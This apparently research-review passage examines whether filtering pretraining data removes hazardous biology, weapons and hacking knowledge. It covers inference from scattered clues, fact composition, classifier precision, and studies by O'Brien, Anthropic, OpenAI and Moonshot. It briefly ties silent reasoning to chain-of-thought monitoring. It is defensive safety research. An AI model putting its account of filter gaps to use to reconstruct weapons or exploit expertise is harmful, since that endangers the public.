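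Inference was easier in this experiment than it would be in pretraining, because GPT-3.5 had already learned a lot about Paris and only had to link a new name to it. If a filter has removed a hazardous fact from the training data, the model has no stored answer to connect the clues to. In a task closer to that situation, the team trained models on the inputs and outputs of unnamed arithmetic functions. The models could often write down the rule, even an unusual one such as *x* + 883, but they did poorly on more complicated functions.

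The training data also included thousands of examples devoted to the hidden facts, whereas clues in web text would be rare and mixed with irrelevant material. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety, but they added that the greater variety of pretraining data might make inference easier.

More recent work has extended the result, but in settings that are not much more realistic. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, after learning descriptions of fictitious chatbots, could infer which of them had produced examples in its training data. This worked for some behaviours but not others. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarises research in which models fine-tuned to choose risky options could sometimes describe themselves as risk-taking, though that description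 never appeared in the training data.

### From a description to a behaviour

A model may also learn to do something from text that only describes it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned models on descriptions of them. They described one, Pangolin, as answering in German. The data contained no examples of Pangolin's answers, so a model that replied in German to a question addressed to Pangolin must have learned to do so from the description.

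Repeating each description 300 times had almost no effect. GPT-3 performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the team attributed the difference to noise. When they used 300 different wordings of each description instead, accuracy rose to 17%. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to connect one document about the company with another about the chatbot. The best model's accuracy on this version was 9%.

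Another of their experiments resembles a test of data filtering. The team fine-tuned two versions of a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, one on all the descriptions and one on all except those of Pangolin. They then trained both by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. A film review written as Pangolin earned up to 1 point for being positive and 10 more for being in German, but the prompt was in English and didn't mention German. After 500 steps, the version that had learned about Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time, while the other version never learned to earn the bonus.

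Removing the documents worked here, but a filter for German text would have kept them, because the descriptions contained no examples of German answers. For a hazardous skill, the equivalent would be documents that mention which technique solves a problem without explaining how to carry it out. They would help only a model that could already use the technique, as all the models in these experiments could already write some German.

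Berglund and colleagues also found a limit on what a model can do with a fact. They fine-tuned a model on a sentence stating that Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014. When they then gave it the start of a sentence about who was mayor that year, it was no more likely to complete it with his name. This failure, known as the reversal curse, fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that the order of phrases in a training document affects its influence.

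The reversal curse gives developers little protection, since a large corpus will often state a common fact in both directions. It also doesn't apply to everything a model learns. In experiments by Treutlein and colleagues, models trained only to predict a function's output could also infer the input from the output. The team suggests that the models had already learned to invert simple functions during pretraining.

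### Joining separately learned facts

Most procedures require a model to combine several facts, and the simplest test is a question that requires combining two. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models facts about fictional characters, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a town called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The training data contained 693 pairs of facts, each in 30 wordings. For 450 of the pairs, it also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn to join facts. The test used the other 243 pairs.

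All four models, including GPT-4o, could state the individual facts. They usually answered the combined question correctly when they could first write out the intermediate step, that Russ is married to Hay, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The team now suspects that training on the marriage teaches a model to produce the name "Hay" as an answer, in a form that it can't use to look up another fact. If the model writes the name down, it can read it like any other word and no longer has this difficulty. The team also tested whether the order of the look-ups was the cause. A model processes a question through a stack of layers, so to answer at once it must find Hay's name in an earlier layer than the one that holds her birthplace. The model still failed when the team trained the earlier layers only on marriages and the later ones only on birthplaces.

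Models also joined two facts with above-chance accuracy when both appeared in the same training document. Accuracy reached about 20% when the models had learned one of the facts in pretraining. For example, they were taught a fictional person's favourite programming language and then asked who created it. The models knew the pretrained fact only about 65% of the time, so they joined roughly a third of the pairs they could have joined. Balesni and colleagues consider this definite evidence that models can join facts silently, but can't explain why joining fails when both facts are new.

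The failure also occurs in pretraining. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled single facts with 97% accuracy, but correctly answered only about 1% of questions that combined two facts, such as when someone's friend was born. The team then added statements that combined two facts in this way, but only for some of the people. With the best mixture of these statements, a model correctly answered 76% of new combined questions about those people, but still only 1% or 2% of those about everyone else.

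The models seem to have learned connections for particular people instead of a general way to join facts. That would help filtering, because a model would need documents that combine facts about the hazardous subject itself, which a filter is most likely to catch. But the data were artificial, and Karmim and colleagues don't know whether related facts that naturally appear together in long documents would have the same effect.

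Results on real questions are harder to interpret, because the training data may link the subject directly to the answer. Without working out the year, a model can name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born if some training document mentions her alongside the United States. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore leave out questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training. Models are still unreliable when shortcuts are available. *Omanic* (2026) reports that models answering directly got only about 60% of multi-step questions right when they had answered every component question correctly.

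The wording of the training text also seems to matter. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) finds that models struggle to use facts in two-step questions when they have learned them mainly as words that occur together. Models fine-tuned on a different kind of text with the same facts did much better. Putting related facts side by side may not be enough for a model to combine them. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reports weak results whether the facts were adjacent or separate in the training data, whereas Balesni and colleagues found more success with facts in the same document.

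These failures would offer little protection against misuse, because nearly all of them occurred when the model had to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. Someone who wants help with a procedure can let the model write for as long as it needs. The failures without written reasoning matter more to people who monitor that reasoning, because they mean the model can reach some conclusions only by writing text that a monitor can read.

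### Composing skills and borrowing from a related field

Fewer experiments have studied how models combine skills than how they combine facts. Treutlein and colleagues taught models 19 arithmetic functions, gave them practice in combining eight of the functions, and then asked them to combine the others. The models performed 6% above the baseline when applying one function to the result of another, and 20% above it when adding or subtracting two functions. The team describes this as a weak ability.

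Methods may be easier to reuse than facts, since Ruis and colleagues found that the same documents influenced models' answers to many different slope questions. A model that has learned general methods for planning experiments may be able to apply them to a subject that a filter removed from its training data. However, it would still need the specific facts, and a plan with one wrong quantity may fail.

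Transfer from a related field is the hardest to assess. If knowing neighbouring topics helps a model learn a missing one, filtering out a whole field should have a more durable effect than filtering out a niche topic, and Casper and colleagues suggest that it does. But the studies they compared used different models, filters and tests, and the niche filters may have missed more of the relevant documents. Durability also depends on how easily a model learns the subject later, which doesn't show whether the model knew it to begin with.

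Other evidence on transfer is mixed. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that protein models depended on data from the viral family in question, which suggests that transfer between families was limited. But narrow training can change a model's general behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises the finding that fine-tuning a model on insecure code makes it misbehave in many other areas. This is weak evidence that a model could acquire missing biological facts in the same way, because a change in behaviour requires no new information.

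### Does the ability grow with model size?

Larger models are probably better at drawing inferences from their training documents and at acting on descriptions in them. Berglund and colleagues found that larger models in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA families were better at behaving like chatbots described in their training data. Even the smallest models could learn to recite the descriptions, but they had more trouble acting on them. Small models also did the tasks worse when the description was in the prompt, so part of the gap is not due to memory.

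In the city experiment, GPT-4's average error in distance was about 180 kilometres, compared with about 280 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also did better on the questions about hidden information in every task where the team compared the two. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, GPT-4o succeeded at some of the inferences and the smaller GPT-4o mini at none. These comparisons suggest that larger models are better at such inferences, but OpenAI's models may differ in design and fine-tuning method as well as size.

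The ability to combine facts without writing out the steps shows less sign of improving with model size. Karmim and colleagues found no gain between 124 million and 774 million parameters when the facts concerned people who had never appeared in combined statements, although all these models are very small. Balesni and colleagues tested much larger models and still consider the effect of size unclear.

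Results are mixed when tests supply the facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that most models with up to eight billion parameters scored close to chance on a two-step question about birth years. The largest standard models reached about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, but lost most of that advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Frontier models do much better, and the best can reliably follow data through five or six steps without writing anything down, according to *Think Fast* (2026). This doesn't show that they can do the same with facts they must recall from training, but it would be unwise to assume that they fail where small models do.

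### Sudden jumps or a misleading measure?

If the ability to combine knowledge grows with model size, developers would like to know whether it grows gradually. So far, "emergent" has described a capability that no single document teaches, but in a well-known dispute it describes an ability that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported many cases in which performance stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute many of these jumps to how researchers measured performance.

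A recipe of ten steps, all of which must be right, illustrates the objection. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets the whole recipe right with probability *p*¹⁰. If larger models raise *p* steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the proportion of perfect recipes rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A test that counts only perfect recipes will therefore show almost no ability and then a jump, even though accuracy on each step improved gradually.

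If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a developer could train small models on a filtered corpus, measure the probability they assign to each correct step, and extrapolate to a larger model. But if some jumps in capability are real, the small models' results may not predict the capability, and the developer would discover it only after training the larger model. A gradual trend would not make the capability less dangerous. A person following a procedure may need every step to be right, so what they can do with the model's help may still change abruptly, even if the change was predictable.

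The experiments on out-of-context reasoning include an example for each side. Treutlein and colleagues trained models on coin flips and asked how biased the coin was. The models' accuracy was low, but those trained on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time gave that answer a higher probability than those trained on a 70% coin. These probabilities revealed learning that the accuracy scores mostly missed, and the team could use them to tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on.

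Balesni and colleagues made a similar check when their models failed to join two new facts. In the two open-weight models, the correct answer was no more probable than a random answer from the same test. There was no progress even on this finer measure, so the choice of metric can't explain the failure.

Both sides of the dispute mainly compare models of different sizes, so neither offers a way to predict a capability from the contents of the training data. That would require comparing models trained on different data as well. Casper and colleagues note that it isn't even clear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

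### An experiment with cheese

Nobody knows whether a frontier model could rebuild hazardous expertise from filtered data, or how much related text it would need to reconstruct a whole procedure. The published experiments mostly use invented facts, small models or fine-tuning, and inferring the withheld answer usually takes one or two steps.

It is also unclear how much long reasoning would help. Writing out intermediate steps makes it easier for a model to combine facts it can recall. But a model can't reason about a clue it has forgotten, and Chang and colleagues' work suggests that it will forget much of what it learned from a passage it saw only once. Long reasoning might therefore help a lot with composition but much less with inference from rare clues.

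Researchers could test this on a harmless subject, such as making blue cheese. They would train models of several sizes from scratch, as O'Brien and colleagues did, on these versions of the same corpus:

- the full corpus;
- a version without the documents that explain how to make blue cheese;
- a version that also lacks indirect clues, such as suppliers' catalogues and reviews that mention the mould;
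- a version that also lacks all other cheese-making.

Researchers would replace whatever they removed with comparable unrelated text, then ask each model for single facts, a complete method and the cause of a spoiled batch of cheese. Each model would answer every question twice, once immediately and once after writing at length. Cheesemakers who didn't know which model was which would grade the answers.

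If models could still describe the method after the explanations were removed, but not after the clues were removed as well, they had probably inferred it. If they failed only after the rest of the material on cheese-making was also removed, transfer would better account for the ability. If models knew the separate techniques and could combine them into a method, that would suggest composition, especially if they could do so only when writing at length.

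A few explanations of blue cheese would probably get past any filter, and a model might learn from those. The researchers could also invent a cheese, write documents that only hint at how to make it, and scatter 10, 100 or 1,000 of them through the corpus to measure how many a model needs to infer the method. An expert cheesemaker should first check that the method can be inferred from the hints. If it can't, a model's failure to find it wouldn't be evidence of a limit in the model.

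With a frontier model, adding the hints during a late stage of training would take less compute. That would work for the invented cheese but not for blue cheese, which the model would already have learned about.

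## Does removing hazardous documents prevent the knowledge?

A filter that misses indirect clues could still be useful if it removed the documents that state hazardous facts outright. Even that is difficult, because these documents are such a tiny part of a pretraining corpus that an accurate filter can discard far more harmless documents than hazardous ones.

Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, and 0.1% of them, or 100,000, are hazardous. A filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It removes 95,000 hazardous documents and misses 5,000, but it also discards 999,000 of the 99.9 million harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, is 95,000 out of 1,094,000, or about 9%.

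For a corpus in which a fraction π of the documents is hazardous, and a filter with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*,

precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π))

When hazardous documents are rare, precision depends mainly on how *f* compares with π. Reaching 50% precision in this example would require cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.1%. Most filters give each document a score and remove those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, but the filter misses more hazardous documents.

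Low precision matters even though the filter removes only 1.1% of the corpus and a developer could replace that with other text. The false positives tend to be about ordinary biology, because those are the harmless documents that look most like hazardous biology. If the corpus has three million biology documents and all the false positives are among them, the filter removes a third of the biology documents.

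### Searching 410 million documents

O'Brien and colleagues filtered their corpus with a list of keywords. In some versions, a trained classifier then reviewed the documents the keywords had flagged. They built both the list and the classifier from the papers that accompany the WMDP benchmark, of which 24,453 contain proxy knowledge and 66,360 cover general biology.

To make the list, a large Llama model processed 15,231 of the proxy papers, picked out scientific terms unlikely to appear in ordinary text, and checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk. The team then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A document with at least two of these terms counted as suspect. Looking up words needs no neural network, so ordinary processors could search the whole corpus. The search flagged 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents, or about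 35 million.

The list includes terms as common as "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine", so a newspaper article about vaccination could easily contain two of them. On a test set, the list caught 98% of the proxy documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were proxy documents. Proxy documents made up more than a third of that test set, and they make up a far smaller share of the web. When the team had the classifier keep every document it rated more likely harmless than not, the pipeline removed only 0.94% of the pretraining data. If that is close to the true share of harmful documents, about eight in nine of the documents the keywords flagged were harmless.

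The classifier is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, and it estimates the probability that a document contains proxy knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues worried that a classifier trained only on scientific papers would miss the same knowledge in other forms, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. They also added about 75,000 web documents labelled by a larger model to the training data. The classifier reads long documents in chunks and flags the whole document if it flags any chunk. For their main experiments, the team preferred removing too much to removing too little, so they set the threshold at 0.0105, which removed any document with an estimated probability of about 1% or more.

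Their "strong" filter uses the keywords alone and removes 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. The "weak" filter does the same for pretraining, but removes annealing documents only if the classifier also flags them. It removes 4.96% of the annealing data, so nearly half of what the keywords flagged stays in. The team replaced the removed documents with others that the keywords had flagged but the classifier had not, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

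Using the classifier on both stages of training takes about 2.6 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, which adds 0.83% to the 3.1 × 10²² needed to train one model. Half of that 0.83% comes from generating synthetic documents to train the classifier. The weak filter adds 0.61%. The computation needed for filtering depends on the size of the corpus, not the size of the model, so it would be a smaller fraction of training for a larger model trained on the same text.

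### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on the original and filtered data to measure the effect of filtering. Every model had the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered datasets were smaller, so those models saw a little of their data twice. This amount of training left all the models weak for their size, but the team stopped there because the unfiltered model had reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, and used the rest of their budget for more filtering experiments.

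The table gives their scores in per cent. Guessing would score about 25% on either version of WMDP-Bio. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The last column is the average of MMLU, two tests of common sense (PIQA and HellaSwag) and one of reading comprehension (LAMBADA).

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP-Bio, robust subset | WMDP-Bio, cloze subset | MMLU | Four general tests |
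|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords | Keywords (the strong filter) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier (the weak filter) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

Every filtered model scored within two points of chance on the cloze questions, which don't include the answer options, but well above chance on the multiple-choice questions. After correction for guessing, the unfiltered model scored about 24% on the multiple-choice questions and the model with the weak filter about 12%. The weak filter therefore seems to have removed nearly all of the knowledge as measured by the cloze questions, but about half as measured by the multiple-choice questions.

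The multiple-choice figure probably overstates the filtered models' knowledge, because a model that has learned ordinary textbook biology can rule out options that contradict it. But the cloze test is a crude measure, since even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on it. A filtered model could therefore score at chance with only a little less knowledge.

The robust subset excludes 405 questions that other models had answered correctly from the options alone. Scores on these questions also fell, from 73.3% for the unfiltered model to 49.1% for the model with the strong filter. Some of what looked like guessing must therefore have relied on biology that the filter removed.

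Filtering did little harm to general knowledge. MMLU fell by 0.1 points with the weak filter and 1.7 with the strong one. The weak filter's higher average on the general tests isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model, because nearly all of the gain came from LAMBADA. Without that test, the averages are 59.0% and 59.2%. Each row of the table also comes from only one model, so a difference of about a point between filters may be chance.

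O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing so much text did so little damage, and concluded that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much. But they drew their filter's keywords from papers in the same collection that experts had used to write the test questions, an advantage that a developer may lack. A filter would probably do worse without expert-labelled examples of the knowledge, or with examples that cover only part of it.

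The team also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on the cloze questions. These scores alone would give a developer little reason to choose filtering, so the case for it depends on what happens when someone tries to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning.

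### Anthropic's six classifiers

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on a wider range of hazards. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of scoring documents:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text;
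- a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a prompt describing what to flag;
- a comparison between an ordinary model and one fine-tuned on harmful documents, which flags a text if the second model predicts it much better;
- the same comparison, but with harmful documents in the second model's prompt instead of in its training;
- FastText, a very cheap classifier that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words;
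- a list of names associated with weapons, which scores a document by how densely they occur.

The team had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless documents, and a version without refusals answered WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. The team left the list of names out of this test because the list covers only some hazards. They scored the other methods by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The prompted Claude model scored highest at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model was second at 0.94.

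A classifier with an F1 of 0.94 can still have low precision when harmful documents are rare. Suppose half the test set was harmful, and the classifier had 94% recall and a 6% false-positive rate. In a corpus where 0.1% of the documents are harmful, about 1.5% of the documents it flagged would be harmful. A developer would need a much stricter threshold than the one that gives the best F1 on the test set.

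Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole corpus would have taken too much computation, so Chen and colleagues scanned the corpus with the small model. They also tried adding the prompted Claude model as a second step. It had scored best in the classifier test, but adding it slightly increased the trained model's harmful knowledge. They suggest that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones used in the test. A filter's score on synthetic examples is therefore a poor substitute for training a model on the filtered data.

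They trained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data with the same number of examples. At the filtering threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it, each with a margin of 0.4 points. They found no significant drop on MMLU, chemistry and biology questions, code, prose or mathematics, although the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds.

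The results of the two experiments are closer than the raw scores suggest. Anthropic's filter lowered its model's score by 2.9 points, while O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter took 12.9 points off their model's score on the full WMDP-Bio test. Much of the difference comes from where the models started. Anthropic's unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, and the filter removed a third of that margin. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model was 27.8 points above chance. Their strong filter removed 46% of that margin, and their weak filter removed 42%.

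The remaining gap could have several causes. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold that left ordinary scores intact, whereas O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much. WMDP's questions are deliberately about related but less dangerous material, so a filter aimed narrowly at harmful text could leave many of the answers in the corpus. Chen and colleagues also used questions from a test that covers chemistry and cybersecurity as well. The two studies can't show how much each cause contributed, because they used different models, data and filters.

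### Why gpt-oss kept its biology

The main evidence against filtering, cited by Casper and colleagues, is its apparent failure in gpt-oss. The source, OpenAI's own *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), describes two changes to the pretraining data. OpenAI removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, with filters it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets to about half their size.

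Wallace and colleagues had no version of gpt-oss trained on the full data, so they compared it with o4-mini, another OpenAI model, which performs about as well on general tests but whose training data did not have the same cut in biology. They trained o4-mini to stop refusing, with the same data they had used to stop gpt-oss from refusing, so that refusals would not lower its scores. o4-mini did no better on biology than gpt-oss, and they concluded that the cut had no substantial effect.

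This comparison tests halving the biology data, a much milder change than removing it. In Kandpal and colleagues' results for BLOOM, accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents. Halving them is about 0.3 of a tenfold step, which suggests that accuracy would fall by around three points. A difference that small could easily go unnoticed when comparing two separately developed models, because one may be better at biology for other reasons.

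The result is even weaker evidence about the filters from GPT-4o. The only relevant difference Wallace and colleagues mention between the models is the cut in biology data, so o4-mini may have had similar filters. Casper and colleagues are right that filtering gave no visible benefit in gpt-oss, but the evidence doesn't show that removing hazardous documents fails.

Wallace and colleagues also conclude, more hopefully, that an attacker who gave gpt-oss more biology text might not gain much, since training on half as much biology hardly lowered the scores. That may be true, but probably because the model had already learned most of what the text would teach it, which would not reassure a developer who wanted it to stay ignorant.

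Other developers' reports don't establish whether filtering prevents hazardous knowledge. By August 2025, Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that none gave precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was, or how they tested the effect. Two developers might both report filtering for biological weapons, yet only one of their models might show little knowledge of them. If one developer removed 0.1% of its documents and the other 10%, that might explain the difference. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell whether filtering itself doesn't work or one company didn't do it thoroughly.

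### Can a filter spare useful biology?

A more basic objection is that no setting of the filter works well. Removing only text about weapons leaves a model with most of the microbiology it would need to help make one. Removing enough microbiology to prevent this would make the model much less useful to people who study diseases or develop vaccines. On this view, better classifiers can't solve the problem, because the harmful and useful tasks need the same knowledge.

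Some of Anthropic's results support the objection. As Chen and colleagues made their filter more aggressive, the model's performance in ordinary chemistry and biology fell most. A milder threshold avoided a significant loss, but the model then kept two thirds of its above-chance score on WMDP.

O'Brien and colleagues' results are the best evidence so far that filtering can remove much of the proxy knowledge without removing much else. With the weak filter, their model's cloze score fell from 36.3% to 26.8%, while its MMLU score hardly changed. They also tested high-school and college biology separately and report only minor effects on general capabilities. Replacing the removed documents with harmless scientific text may have helped, because the model still saw plenty of biology. They expect that better filters could give the same protection while removing far less. Such a filter might cut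 single tokens and leave the rest of a document in place.

But their tests would not have detected the losses described in the objection. The team left virology and medical genetics out of the harmless biology questions because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP-Bio, but they are also where a useful model would be most likely to get worse. The remaining questions go no further than college level, and a model that scores 45% on MMLU has little advanced biology to lose. The results show that a model can keep student-level biology without most of the proxy knowledge, but not that it would still be useful to a virologist.

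Most users of a general chatbot never ask about reverse genetics, and those who do are mostly scientists. So a company that runs its own model could give the public a filtered version and give registered biologists a version trained further on the removed documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which a filtered model can consult a database of dual-use knowledge only when working for a trusted user. Neither arrangement would work for an open-weight model, since everyone downloads the same parameters. Its developer has to decide whether the protection from filtering is worth the loss to science.

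The answer may also depend on model size. If larger models need more extensive filtering, a filter that removes little ordinary biology from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model might have to remove much more of it for a frontier model.

### Hacking and defence

Useful and harmful knowledge are even harder to separate in computer security, where attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. Defenders often prove that a flaw is real by writing a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Many documents cover both exploits and how to find and fix flaws, so it is hard for a filter to remove one and keep the other.

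Hacking also depends less on rare facts. A model learns how programs manage memory and check passwords from ordinary code and manuals, and that is much of what it needs to see how they fail. Ruis and colleagues found that models learn methods from many documents that show how to do something. If that holds for programming, a filter could remove every tutorial on hacking and leave most of the skill intact. Removing the ordinary code as well would ruin the model for programming help, one of the main reasons companies build such models.

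In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to reduce the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November. According to The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data but kept general coding skills. It said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot still claims the model rivals the top American ones at coding.

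The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot found hacking content in both its midtraining text and its reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. A model that practises finding vulnerabilities can get better at it without reading about hacking. Filtering only the text would miss this source, so Moonshot also removed such tasks.

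Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version that had no such restrictions. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unrestricted version scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. The restricted model failed twice as often but still succeeded in about four out of five cases. This comparison is more direct than the one for gpt-oss because the two versions differ mainly in the restrictions. No outside group has verified the figures.

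The experiment also removed data only from later training, not from the first stage. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as a further-trained successor to Kimi K3, built on the same base. Its parameters therefore probably still held whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining when Moonshot began removing data. The 9.5-point difference indicates how much the later material contributed, and filtering from the start might produce a larger difference.

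K3.1 Pro also did better on Moonshot's test than K3, which was already good at hacking. In an evaluation published by NIST, the American standards agency, K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, but NIST concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Moonshot's filtering made K3.1 Pro worse at hacking than it would otherwise have been, but other improvements in training more than offset this.

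## What happens when the filter makes mistakes?

A filter can miss hazardous documents, and because such documents are rare, most of what it discards may be harmless. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a safety classifier that scored more than a trillion tokens and rated 4.7% of the documents harmful. When the researchers re-annotated 975 documents that it had rated severe, they confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. Typical mistakes included safety data sheets, source code and website ownership records.

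An audit of flagged documents can't show how many harmful ones the classifier missed, and the model trains on those like any other text. If Chang and colleagues' learnability threshold is real, a few scattered misses may do no harm. But small misses mattered in *Beyond Data Filtering*, in which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. The models' Spanish improved quickly once even a small share of the Spanish stories got through. A language is easy to learn from the documents a filter misses, though, because every Spanish story teaches some of it, while a rare fact may appear in only a few documents.

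Developers can respond to these mistakes by filtering smaller pieces of text, so that each mistake affects less text, or by keeping all the text and controlling which parameters are trained on the hazardous part.

### Filtering words instead of documents

If a 300-page travel diary includes a soup recipe in one sentence, a document filter must either keep the recipe or remove the whole diary. Models can learn a surprising amount from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on English documents but picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

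In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) use this example to argue for filtering individual tokens. Their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

They first needed to know which tokens were medical. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Language models described the features of an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, and picked out the medical ones. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600. They labelled tokens in two steps:

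1. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features respond to it far more strongly than average (by four standard deviations).
2. A token next to a medical one also counts if at least one of the features responds to it at all. This step repeats until no more tokens qualify.

The second step is meant to catch whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter". Running a nine-billion-parameter model over a whole corpus would take too much computation, so they trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It combines a model that reads left to right with one that reads right to left, because the words on both sides can show whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. Its F1 score on web text was 0.89, compared with 0.81 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, the model O'Brien and colleagues used for documents.

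There are two ways to filter a token once it has a label. Loss masking leaves it in the text but doesn't train the model to predict it. If *m*ᵢ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, the training loss is

loss = −Σ *m*ᵢ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁)

If "ground almonds" is masked in the sentence "They thicken the soup with ground almonds and serve it at the feast", training never rewards the model for producing those words after "thicken the soup with". But the model still reads them when it learns to predict "and serve it", so it may learn something about them from context. Removal prevents this by also replacing the words with a placeholder, which makes the rest of the sentence harder to follow.

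Rathi and Radford compared token and document filters on models with 521 million parameters, at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering preserved more knowledge of biology. They then trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They calculated that an unfiltered model would need about 30 times less compute to predict medical text as well as the largest models trained with document filtering, and more than 7,000 times less to match the largest models trained with token removal.

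These ratios can be converted to model sizes because the researchers increased the training data in step with the parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. On that basis, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. With token removal, it did about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million. The smallest model they trained had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to rely on extending the trend beyond their data.

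Loss also overstates how well masking works, because masking changes it directly, so the researchers tested the largest models with questions too. Both kinds of filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to about chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects. When the filtered models were asked open medical questions, their answers were often nonsense, and one said that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria".

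After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests, even though filtering might make it harder for a model to recognise the hazardous questions it should refuse. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a token-filtered model only has to tell words it has trained on from words it hasn't. The token-filtered model was worse than an unfiltered one at telling two removed subjects apart, such as neurology and infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily train it to answer questions on one and refuse the other.

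### How bad can the labels be?

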